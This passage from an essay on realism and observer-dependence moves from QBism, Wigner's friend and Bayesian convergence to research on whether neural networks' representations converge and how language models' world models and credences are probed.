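Fuchs and Stacey also write the rule without any quantum states. They imagine a special reference measurement with d² possible results R₁, R₂ and so on, where d is 2 for spin. Let P(Rᵢ) be someone's credence that the reference measurement would give result Rᵢ, and P(E|Rᵢ) their credence in a later result E if it did. If they skip the reference measurement and go straight to the later one, their credence in E should be

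Q(E) = Σ [(d + 1) × P(Rᵢ) − 1/d] × P(E|Rᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over all the reference results.

Take someone who is certain that a spin will come out "up" along the vertical. If one reference result also points straight up, their credences for the four results are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. After the first, they would be certain of "up", and after any of the others they would give it 1/3. If they actually make the reference measurement and then the vertical one, ordinary probability theory gives "up" a chance of

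1/2 × 1 + 3 × (1/6 × 1/3) = 2/3

If they skip it, the formula turns the 1/2 into 3 × 1/2 − 1/2 = 1 and each 1/6 into 3 × 1/6 − 1/2 = 0, and so gives

1 × 1 + 3 × (0 × 1/3) = 1

as it should. Someone who reasoned that the skipped measurement must have had *some* result, whether or not anybody made it, would have said 2/3.

### Why a rule for betting reflects the world

The skater who had a credence of 0.99 that the ice would hold and 0.05 that it would not was bound to lose 4p. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Someone who says 2/3 in both of the cases above faces no such guaranteed loss, because the two numbers concern different experiments that nobody can perform on the same particle at the same time. Logic alone therefore doesn't require the Born rule. *A Quantum-Bayesian Route to Quantum-State Space* (2009) calls it an empirical addition to the rules that protect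 people from Dutch books. *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* (2020) derives it from those rules, but only for someone who already believes that the system is quantum.

The extra ingredient has to come from the world. *Extending the Agent in QBism* (2020) compares it to a rule about how things fall, which is good advice on Earth but useless to an astronaut. Fuchs and Stacey think people in a different kind of world might need a rule with a different mathematical form. Any agent would do well to use quantum mechanics, and *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) treats this as evidence about the situation all agents share.

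QBists can therefore reject the charge that they have given up on describing reality. In *Respecting One's Fellow*, DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack (2020) also reject the charge that QBists believe only in their own minds. They define a measurement as an action on the world outside the agent, and point out that this world can surprise the agent.

These answers are fair, but they bring QBism closer to realism than its vocabulary suggests. "Everyone should bet by this rule" is good advice only if the world is a certain way for everyone. Fuchs and Stacey accept that the standard is objective, and say the real mystery is why the Born rule holds. A realist would say that a description of the world ought to answer that question. The Born rule also differs from relativity's rule, which converts one observer's figures into another's. For QBists, the Born rule connects one person's credences with each other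 and does not constrain anyone else's.

*Delirium Quantum* (Fuchs 2009) reprints letters in which the physicist Howard Wiseman made a related complaint, along with Fuchs's replies. Wiseman called it a "cop-out" to put everything in terms of gambling commitments. Suppose someone believes that every World Cup football contains a bomb with a 50 per cent chance of exploding at each goal. If their bets are consistent, what is bad about this belief? Wiseman thought one could answer only by saying what is objectively likely to happen.

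Fuchs replied that there is no finished universe for such an answer to describe. He was trying out the idea, taken partly from Rorty and the pragmatists, that the universe, including its laws, is "still under construction". If he is right, a complete description is impossible because the universe is not yet complete. But this does little to resolve the football example. A QBist can say that few people who have watched many goals could fit a belief in the bomb with their other beliefs. Wiseman wanted to say that the believer is wrong about footballs, and QBists don't allow any probability to be wrong in that sense.

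### Wigner's friend

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner described a case in which two people seem to use quantum theory correctly and contradict each other. His friend measures a particle's spin in a sealed laboratory and sees a result, say "up". Wigner, who is outside, treats the particle and the friend as one large quantum system and gives it the state

Φ = α (spin up, friend saw up) + β (spin down, friend saw down)

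The squared sizes of α and β are the probabilities of the answers she will give if he asks what she saw.

This matters because the combination Φ has consequences that neither half has, so Φ does not simply mean that one of the two things happened and Wigner does not know which. When the two results are equally likely, a measurement on the whole laboratory would in principle be certain to give a result called "+" if Φ is correct, but would give "+" only half the time if the laboratory were already in one of the two conditions. Nobody can make this measurement on a laboratory with a person inside, and perhaps nobody ever will, but physicists see effects of this kind in atoms.

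Wigner thought it absurd to describe a friend with the quantum state Φ, because it implied that she had been in "suspended animation" until he questioned her. He concluded that the equations of quantum theory must fail for conscious beings.

For QBists, Φ is a list of Wigner's bets about what he will experience if he does one thing or another to the laboratory. It does not describe his friend, so he can use it and still believe that she saw a definite result.

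Veronika Baumann and Časlav Brukner made the problem harder to dismiss with a version in which Wigner and his friend disagree about the same written mark. Wigner performs the difficult measurement and writes the result on a piece of paper that his friend can read. He is certain of "+". She has seen "up", so she seems entitled to use only the first half of Φ, which gives "+" a probability of 1/2.

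DeBrota and colleagues reply that the friend must not assign a quantum state to herself. Assigning one would commit her to a probability of answering "up" when Wigner asks, though she is free to answer "down" or not answer at all. They say she should instead treat Wigner, the laboratory and the paper as the system she is acting on. What she should expect to read then depends on her other beliefs about that system, which Baumann and Brukner do not specify.

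This removes the contradiction, but it leaves the friend with no answer when she asks what to expect on the paper, even though she knows how the experiment works and what she saw. QBists would say that she is asking for a view of the experiment from outside, which no user of the theory has.

### When an atom counts as an observer

In relational quantum mechanics, which Carlo Rovelli proposed in the 1990s, an observer doesn't need beliefs. It can be any physical system that interacts with another, even a single atom. The spin is up relative to the friend, because she has interacted with the particle, but neither up nor down relative to Wigner, who has not interacted with anything in the laboratory. An object has a speed only relative to something else, and Rovelli says the same of all the properties in a quantum state.

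Here, what is true depends on the observer's physical contact with things, not on anyone's opinions or needs, so this dependence does little to support pragmatism.

Terris (2026), in *The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics*, argues that this notion of an observer is too minimal for science. An interaction is over in a moment, but someone testing a theory has to compare results from different times. Terris therefore requires a full observer to record results, keep the records, and relate them as parts of one history. A single particle with two possible states can take part in an interaction, but it would need additional memory to meet these conditions.

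Terris also proposes a mathematical test of whether records belong together. For three records it is

⟨φ| Π₃ Π₂ Π₁ |ψ⟩ / ⟨φ|ψ⟩ ≠ 0

where ψ and φ are the initial and final states of the observer's memory and each Π stands for one recorded result. If the expression is zero, no single history could include all three. Suppose Bob remembers making tea, then finding coffee in the cup, then finding tea again. These memories do not contradict each other, since they concern different times, but they form one history only if something could have happened in between, such as someone swapping the cups.

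The requirement of memory is convincing. Something that keeps no trace of what happened to it can't confirm a theory, and neither a positivist nor a pragmatist would say it holds beliefs. The test is rather weak because it excludes only impossible sequences, so Bob's memory of the coffee could pass it and still be false. Terris also leaves open what makes someone the same observer at two different times.

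### Keeping a state that belongs to the world

Other physicists keep the observer out of the description. In David Bohm's theory of 1952, particles always have definite positions and the quantum state guides their movements, so the friend saw one result whether or not Wigner knows it. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the quantum state of the whole universe just keeps evolving. After the measurement, the friend saw "up" in one branch and "down" in another, and Φ correctly describes both. A third group changes the equations so that large systems settle into one condition by themselves. Wigner wanted roughly this, but with a special role for consciousness.

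These theories have drawbacks. In Bohm's, a particle's behavior can depend instantly on another particle far away. Everett's followers have to explain what it means to call one result more probable when both occur. In the third group's theories, "+" would not be certain, so Wigner's difficult measurement could in principle refute them.

The physicist Sean Carroll, who follows Everett's many-worlds interpretation, has suggested that QBists will eventually accept it too. Fuchs and Stacey answer that in their formulation even the rule for how a quantum state changes with time is a personal judgement, so there is no universal state to divide into branches.

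Bohm's and Everett's theories agree with ordinary quantum mechanics about every measurement anyone has made, so the experiments do not force us to say that what is true depends on the observer. But anyone who denies it has to accept other claims that are hard to accept. A strict positivist might compare the followers of Bohm and Everett to Ayer's two philosophers in front of the Goya, who agree about every brushstroke and have no factual question left to settle. Few of the physicists involved would accept the comparison, because they think they disagree about how many copies of Wigner's friend are in the laboratory.

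### A list that no inhabitant could write

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used a much simpler universe, the Game of Life, to argue with Worley in the comments on *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*. The mathematician John Conway invented the game, which is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A large enough grid can contain a working computer, and so perhaps thinking inhabitants.

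Byrnes pointed out that he could completely describe an N by N grid of cells by writing down N² ones and zeros for each step. He called this a view from nowhere. Another commenter asked how an inhabitant of the grid could write the list. Byrnes answered that none could, because the list would be far too long for anything inside the grid to hold, but that it would still be correct.

Worley was inclined to call the idea of such a view nonsense for anyone inside a universe. Worley compared us to pieces on a chessboard, which can see the board only from their own squares. An inhabitant who talks about the complete list has inferred it from inside the grid, and will make mistakes if they forget this and build everything else on the list.

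Byrnes then imagined an inhabitant who cannot recite the list but is 99.99 per cent sure, correctly, that it obeys certain rules. Worley first said that the inhabitant was right by coincidence. Byrnes replied that the inhabitant's predictions had kept coming true, which is the ordinary way to earn confidence in a hypothesis. Worley accepted that someone could treat the complete list as a hypothesis and become almost certain of it, and objected only to assuming it from the start.

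That concedes the main point, because a hypothesis that can be true is not nonsense. Worley's warning about where to start is reasonable, but it concerns how the inhabitants know about the list, not whether the list is correct.

Byrnes knows that the universe in his example consists of cells because he stipulated it, but we have no such stipulation for ours. In relativity, observers do not all share a single sequence of steps. In quantum theory, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that one cannot list in advance the results of every possible measurement if each result must be the same whatever else one measures with it. A follower of Bohm can still list the positions of the particles, whereas a QBist doubts that there is any list. Byrnes showed that a description without an observer makes sense, but whether our universe has such a description is partly a question for physics. Even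 in the grid, an inhabitant who read the whole list would, like the skater with the perfect map, still have to work out which pattern of cells they were.

Worley's own account treats truth as predicted experience, which is close to the older positivism. A reader of the same post suggested that this was still a correspondence theory, with experience in place of the territory. Worley replied that predictions are experiences too, so experience would only be corresponding to itself.

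Worley also asked what difference could remain between "the snow is white" and "the snow looks white to me". Schlick's answer, which did not require a hidden territory, was that "the snow is white" also predicts what other people will report and what a camera will record. Someone in pink goggles can therefore discover that the snow only looked pink.

### Every test needs a test

In *Fundamental Uncertainty*, Worley moves from experience to usefulness. The argument starts from an old puzzle, the problem of the criterion. To know whether a claim is true, we need a way to test it, and to trust that test, we need another test to show that it is a good one. A surveyor trusts a ruler because it agrees with a second ruler, and trusts the second because it agrees with a laboratory standard. Eventually the surveyor either reasons in a circle or assumes something without proof.

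Worley concludes that people have to make assumptions, and that they choose the ones that help them achieve their goals. Which assumptions help depends on what people care about, so Worley writes that "the truth that can be known is not independent of us."

In *Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction* (2026), the reviewer S.K. mostly accepts the argument up to its last step. What people know depends on where they direct their efforts, because they study most closely the parts of the world that matter to them. But this affects which truths they find, and it does not follow that those truths depend on their caring about them.

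TAG, in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, makes a similar objection, warning against thinking that "one can make things true just by believing them". TAG also doubts that the circle is as harmful as it looks. A circular proof is worthless because one can prove anything that way. But when people use past success to justify relying on past success, they start from evidence they did not choose, and that evidence can count against their conclusion.

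The trouble seems to come from the phrase "the truth that can be known," which has two readings. It can refer to the selection of truths that people are able to learn, in which case Worley's conclusion is plausible but amounts to little more than the claim that observers choose their questions. It can also refer to what makes those truths true, but nothing in the argument supports the conclusion on that reading. Worley does not seem to intend the second reading consistently, since the book also includes the line "The truth will still be there, waiting for you to know."

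Worley could say that caring affects how much evidence people demand, as well as which questions they ask. A parent may want twenty drill holes before letting a child skate, while a stunt driver is satisfied with two. After seeing the same two holes, the driver will believe that the ice is sound and the parent will suspend judgement. Both attitudes may be reasonable, given what each has to lose. But if the two holes missed a thin patch, the driver's belief is still false.

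## Do different observers arrive at the same description?

The parent and the stunt driver saw the same two drill holes but disagreed about the ice. If they keep drilling, they will presumably agree about where it is thin. Observer-independent realists likewise expect careful inquirers to arrive at one inventory of the world. A pragmatist who thinks people divide up the world to suit their purposes expects several inventories to last, because skaters and physicists will keep wanting different things. The pragmatist Peirce is an exception, since he defined truth as the opinion investigators would finally share.

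### How opinions merge

In 1962 the American statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that evidence brings people's predictions together under certain conditions. Two people must see the same evidence and revise their credences by Bayes' rule, which raises the credence of each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly it predicted what happened. They must also agree on what is impossible, so that neither gives a credence of zero to anything the other thinks might happen. Each of them can then be certain that, as the observations x₁, x₂ and so on come in, their credences P and Q about the future will merge:

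largest difference between P(A | x₁ … xₙ) and Q(A | x₁ … xₙ) → 0

Here A can be any event still to come.

Suppose they are tossing a coin that may be biased. The first person thinks every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). The second strongly suspects that the coin favours heads, and starts from Beta(20,2). Someone with Beta(a,b) expects heads with probability a/(a + b), and adds 1 to a for each head and 1 to b for each tail. So they begin at 0.500 and 0.909. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, their estimates are

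(1 + 500) / (2 + 1,000) = 0.500 and (20 + 500) / (22 + 1,000) = 0.509

The theorem sets no deadline, however. After ten tosses with five heads, the second person would still have been at 0.78.

A third person, who is certain that the coin lands heads nine times in ten, will never come to agree with them. This person has zero credence in any other bias, and Bayes' rule can't raise a credence of zero, so they attribute the 500 tails to chance and still expect heads with probability 0.9.

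Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the heads and tails had alternated perfectly, the first two people would still have agreed on about 0.5 for the next toss, because neither had considered an alternating pattern possible.

The theorem also assumes that both people describe the evidence in the same terms, here as heads and tails. A skater who sorts ice into safe and unsafe and a physicist who records temperatures do not start with shared terms. Even people who describe the evidence in the same terms may explain it differently.

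Newton explained falling by a force that pulls bodies towards each other. In the 1920s the French mathematician Élie Cartan rewrote Newton's theory without the force. In his version, matter curves spacetime, and a falling body follows the straightest path available. A ball dropped from 120 metres lands after 4.9 seconds on either theory, and no other observation distinguishes them. Newton's inventory of what exists contains a gravitational force, while Cartan's contains curved spacetime instead. Two people using these theories could have the same credences about every future observation, so more evidence would give neither of them a reason to switch. Philosophers still argue about whether these are two notations for one theory. A realist who says they are has to explain what makes the two inventories the same, and cannot get the answer from the predictions.

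### Comparing what networks learn

People are poor test subjects for this question because they have similar bodies and learn from one another. Artificial neural networks are more useful because researchers can train them separately and compare the results. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called the representation of that item. We can think of each list as a point in space, where items the network treats as similar lie close together.

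In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. They compared this to the view in the philosophy of science that successive theories converge on the truth.

The main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Each comparison paired a vision model, which was given the pictures, with a language model, which was given the captions. For each picture, the test found the ten other pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten other captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. If three of the ten matched, the item scored 0.3, and the two models' score was the average over all items. Chance alone would give about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, though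 the scores only reached 0.16. Among 78 vision models, those that could do many tasks also resembled one another more than the weaker ones did.

They also gave a reason to expect agreement between pictures and text. Suppose that ice appears in 5 per cent of scenes, skates in 2 per cent, and both together in 1 per cent. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.1 per cent, so they occur together ten times as often as chance would predict. Statisticians call the logarithm of this ratio the pointwise mutual information:

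log [0.01 / (0.05 × 0.02)] = log 10 ≈ 2.3

Huh and colleagues compared how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. They showed that one kind of network, which learns to tell which observations occur close together, will make the similarity of two things equal the logarithm of this ratio, apart from a constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one sentence, the ratios would be the same for pictures and sentences, so the similarities would be too. They acknowledged that real pictures and sentences differ in what they convey. For example, no photograph corresponds exactly to "I believe in the freedom of speech".

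### How much do they agree?

A score of 0.16 is well above chance but far below 1, and most of the later debate is about what it means. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with much larger collections. One pair of models scored 0.135 with 1,024 items to choose from and only 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest picture to a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

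Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to about 250 words, so missing information doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The researchers compared the two kinds of model to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as each species perceives it.

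They also found that recent language models no longer moved closer to vision models as they got better at reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. With careful captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. They found no significant correlation between this agreement and skill at mathematics. The highest agreement scores between vision and language models were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

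Part of the apparent convergence was an artefact of network size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher even on unrelated data. They shuffled the captions to measure how high the scores would be without any real connection, and corrected for this. The correlation between agreement and capability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 on one that compares lists of neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

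*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also found little agreement about distances, but it found that capable models increasingly agree on the set of short links that joins a whole collection together, which suggests more than local agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) checked these links and found that about 88 per cent of the shared ones join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the result mostly repeats the earlier evidence of local agreement. It also argues that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend, so it remains open whether the overall arrangement converges.

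The most interesting support comes from how representations affect a model's output. For each word, researchers can find the change to a network's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a single rotation, fitted on some words, roughly turns one model's set of changes into another's, including for words left out of the fitting. When the researchers took the change for a word from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision–language model's representation of one region of a picture, the model changed its answer about what was in that region. Pragmatists should find this agreement in functional role more telling than agreement about neighbours.

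These results suggest that observers share broad categories rather than a full description. Two networks can agree on which pictures are most alike without sharing an ontology. For example, they could place the same two pictures side by side, one network because both pictures show ice and the other because both are mostly white.

### Are some summaries natural?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed a hypothesis that could explain why different observers agree even roughly. According to this natural abstraction hypothesis, efficient summaries are features of the world, so very different minds will find the same ones. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but their collisions soon scramble the details of how each one was moving. After that, anyone who knows the air's energy, volume and number of molecules can predict its behaviour about as well as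 they could with any longer description they could obtain.

Wentworth and David Lorell made the idea more precise with what they call a natural latent. This is a quantity that we can work out from any one part of a system, and once we know it, the parts don't help us predict each other. The coin's chance of heads is an approximate example. We can estimate it from the first 1,000 tosses or the second 1,000, and once we know it, neither batch helps us predict the other. They proved that if two people make the same predictions about the parts, and one uses a natural latent, then anything the other uses to explain the connections between the parts must contain roughly the same information. This goes beyond Blackwell and Dubins because it leads from shared predictions to a shared concept.

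But both people have to divide the system into the same parts, and the theorem does not specify how. A summary is also enough only for certain questions. Energy, volume and the number of molecules are enough to predict the pressure of uranium gas in a tank, but an engineer at an enrichment plant also needs to know what share of the molecules contain the lighter kind of uranium. The gas determines which numbers are enough only once someone has chosen a purpose.

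A similar condition appears in a theorem about networks. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, studied networks that learn from pairs of inputs which their trainers present as two views of the same thing. Suppose that a vision network and a text network observe the same states of the world, and that their trainers pair the same states. In an idealized setting, for any state z,

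vision(picture of z) = Q₁h(z) and text(caption of z) = Q₂h(z)

where h is the same for both networks, and Q₁ and Q₂ are rotations, which leave all distances unchanged.

Networks agree less when their trainers use different kinds of pairs. Balestriero and LeCun trained two text networks of the same design on the same captions. One learned from pairs of different captions of the same photograph, and its agreement score with a vision network was 0.062. The other learned from pairs of fragments of a single caption and scored 0.047, partly because it retained information about the wording. Among vision networks, one trained on pairs of crops of a photograph also agreed more with another trained on crops than with one trained on different frames of a video.

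Both sides can use this result. Trainers pair two photographs of a scene because they care about the scene and not the camera's position. Balestriero and LeCun point out that a system that acts through a camera has to keep track of that position, so what the networks share depends on what their trainers chose to count as the same thing. But the scene stays put while the camera moves, whatever the trainers choose, and a network that ignores the camera's position can match a text network only because there is a scene for both to represent.

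### Other reasons to agree

Networks might also agree because people build them alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike before training, when their settings were random, than afterward. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a model's design family predicted its agreement with other models better than its maker or data source did. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), networks learned to predict how a scene would change. This shared task made some networks with the transformer design, which most language models use, more alike, but a network with an older design remained different from them.

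Shared data is harder to rule out. Vision models and language models rarely learn from the same files, but people often choose to photograph and write about the same things. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) treats separating shared data from shared world structure as an open question. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained networks of the same design on ordinary photographs, satellite images or biological images. The largest networks, trained on the greatest number of ordinary photographs, responded most like human brains. This suggests that networks come to resemble us partly because we train them on images of the things we look at.

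*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models of molecules, materials and proteins grow more alike as they improve, which is some evidence that the effect extends beyond photographs and captions. But most of the molecules and materials compared come from databases whose values chemists calculated with the same family of approximations, so the models may have learned the same approximations as well as the same physics.

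A shared world, task and design do not guarantee agreement either. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks with different training histories became equally accurate at recognising handwritten digits, but their internal representations still differed after 50,000 training steps. The networks had only one narrow task, which may be why their representations did not have to converge.

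### One world, different tasks

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, came closest to separating these causes. The experiment used 5,075 real cities. The networks were given only code names for the cities and the answers to geometrical questions, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two lines between cities cross. They were never given a map or coordinates.

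Park first trained a separate network on each of seven tasks. These networks arranged the same cities in very different ways, although nearly all learned their task well. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common, with a similarity of about 0.85 in most of the layers compared. In a network trained on all seven tasks, a simple plot of the representations showed a recognisable map of the world.

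This is good evidence that varied tasks can lead different learners to the same description, much as varied goals favoured accurate perception in Berke and colleagues' simulated animals. But all seven tasks depend only on where the cities are, not on their altitude, climate or language, so even networks with no task in common needed information about location. The networks also all had the same design.

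The agreement was fragile in another way. Park taught the network that had learned all seven tasks about 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic. When it learned about them mainly through distances, it could not use them in the other tasks. Its single map of the old cities did not include the new ones.

To separate the effects of a common world from those of common interests, researchers would have to vary the two independently. They could give each city several unrelated properties, such as location, altitude and climate, and choose tasks by a random rule so that human interests do not decide what matters. Some networks would get tasks that reward the same distinctions and others tasks that reward different ones, which Dalla Riva's measure could check. The researchers would also use several network designs and repeat the experiment in a second world, where the cities keep their names but their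 properties are reassigned at random.

If networks from the two worlds agree, the cause must be something other than the world, such as their design or the names. If networks in the same world agree only when their tasks reward the same distinctions, shared interests are the better explanation. The shared world is the better explanation if they agree even when their designs differ and their tasks reward different distinctions.

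A network with no use for altitude will probably not record it, but that would not refute realism, because the skater's list and the physicist's list can both be parts of one inventory. Researchers would therefore also have to test whether the networks' descriptions fit together. For instance, they could train a third network to combine them and answer questions that need both, such as which city above 1,000 metres is nearest to a given port. This should be possible in a simulated world, because the programmer wrote a single list of its properties. Recordings of a real lake, made by radar, thermometers and underwater microphones, would be a harder test, since nobody has written the lake's inventory.

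## Reading an AI system's beliefs: an inner map or a pattern in behaviour

Comparing two networks shows how alike they are, but not whether either believes anything. People ask this most often about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Suppose someone describes a frozen lake to a language model and asks whether a van can cross. To find out what the model takes to be true of the ice, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. They can also ask it many related questions and look for a pattern in the answers.

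Activations mean nothing to a person who looks at them directly, so researchers use probes. A probe is a simple function that takes activations as input and outputs a fact, such as the thickness of the ice. Researchers run the network on many sentences whose facts they already know, fit the probe to some of them and test it on the rest.

### A map inside the network

Researchers often say that a network which passes such a test has a "world model", but they use the term loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term now covers video generators, learned simulators and models that predict the results of actions. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a stricter definition that covers only how a network represents the current state of the world. They leave the effects of actions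 for later work.

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a living room. A person can look at the room and mark the robot's position on a floor plan. Alternatively, the robot's camera can take a picture, the network can turn the picture into activations, and a probe can turn the activations into a position on the plan. The network contains a world model if the person and the probe always arrive at the same mark. In symbols, for every state *w* of the room,

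φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

where φ is the person's marking, α is the camera, f is the network up to the point where researchers read it, and g is the probe. This is correspondence on a small scale, between the activations and something that a person can establish without them.

Both φ and g have to be simple. Otherwise, researchers could put a whole image-recognition program into the probe, and its success would show little about the network. A common rule is that the probe may only add up activations with fixed weights, which makes it a *linear* probe. φ may be simple enough if a person can do the marking quickly.

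Some uninteresting cases still satisfy the equation, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. They call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the network's input. For instance, language models' activations contain a rough map of the world's cities, but counts of which words occur together also contain some geography. Finding the map in the activations is therefore not enough to show that the network learned it.

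A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function could compute it from the network's output. A network that rates book reviews must produce a rating, so finding one among its activations is unsurprising. In 2017, however, researchers trained a network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron whose activation showed whether the reviewer was pleased.

The same researchers then held that neuron at a fixed value while the network wrote. At one value it wrote favourable reviews, and at another, hostile ones. This makes the world model *causal*, because changing it changes the output as one would expect if the world had changed. Finally, a world model is *local* if it works only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

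They don't accept perfect performance as a substitute for any of this. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without error by using a table of all the possible sequences of moves, of which there are about 550,000. It would only be finding a row and copying out the answer, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

### The Othello board

The definition grew out of earlier work on Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board and turn over lines of each other's discs. Kenneth Li and other researchers trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules, and it learned to output legal moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that probes could read the position of the discs from the network's activations. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a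 different position, the network's moves changed to fit that position.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with an analogy. Someone playing Othello hears a bird outside calling out legal moves, then finds two kinds of seeds on the ground, laid out exactly like the current board. The natural conclusion is that the bird is keeping track of the game. If someone moved a seed and the bird's calls changed to match, there would be little doubt that it was.

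Linear probes failed in this first study when used to classify each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that they succeed when used to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if it is "mine" when black is to move, or "yours" when white is to move, and a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, cannot work out that kind of either-or. The network represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move, which bears on whether a description can leave the observer out.

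A pragmatist can fairly say that the network's categories, "mine" and "yours", suited its task, since which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is. But anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate those categories into black and white.

Later investigators found that the network relied on fragile rules of thumb as well as the map in its play. Li and colleagues conclude that a world model may explain only part of what a network does.

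### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing the belief predicts its behaviour well enough, so they would not need to look inside the network. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) trace this view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett and note that it requires no particular internal structure.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, without taking a position on whether predicting behaviour is all there is to belief. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

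Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. One asked for a probability, and two asked the model to choose from five ranges of probability or five degrees of likelihood. The other thirteen asked for decisions. When the case was a patient, one of these asked whether to recommend screening. Four told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent. Another four offered a bet, and the last four specified how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

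Smolin and Wilder matched these decisions by the probability at which each becomes worthwhile. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness is above 1/3. Screening is worthwhile above the same probability if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. A model with a consistent credence should therefore either take the bet and screen the patient, or do neither.

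They then assumed that one hidden number for each case, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers, and they interpret it as the model's credence. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula amounts to

odds of "yes" = [odds given by z / odds at the threshold]^β

where the odds for any probability p are p/(1 − p), the threshold is the probability at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β measures how sharply it responds. Suppose that z is 0.6, which gives odds of 1.5, and that the threshold is 1/3, which gives odds of 0.5. If β is 4, the odds that the model accepts the bet are 3⁴, or 81 to 1. If β is only 1, they are 3 to 1, and the model will often turn down a bet that its own credence favours.

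Smolin and Wilder estimated the threshold and β for each prompt, then made predictions about cases they had kept aside. They worked out z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. Then they predicted the reports from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5.

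For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Using two hidden numbers instead of one made hardly any difference. For the best models, the probability a model gave when asked directly had more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all its other answers combined. Predictions for these models also stayed accurate when the researchers tested their formula on a domain and a way of framing the decision that they had left out.

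Less capable models were much harder to predict. Their decisions depended more on wording, and they often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed differently. Smolin and Wilder think even these models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, although they may not hold them as probabilities.

This method is close to Ramsey's way of measuring credence and has the same limits. Consistent answers need not be accurate, and the content of the belief comes from the question. If a model responded only to how ill a patient *sounded* in the description, one number would still predict all 16 answers, but it would be a mistake to read that number as a credence about kidney disease. The results are good evidence that capable models have something that functions as a credence, but weaker evidence of what that credence is about.

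### Model, conversation or character

It is also unclear who or what has the belief. A company trains one network, but thousands of people may use it at once in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every domain. They asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which passage it had written.

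They could still use answers that followed one passage to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. This suggests we should attribute general knowledge, such as what kidney disease is, to the trained network. An opinion about a particular patient may belong only to the network together with the text it has written so far. People also change their minds as they think, but one person does not normally reach five conclusions in parallel.

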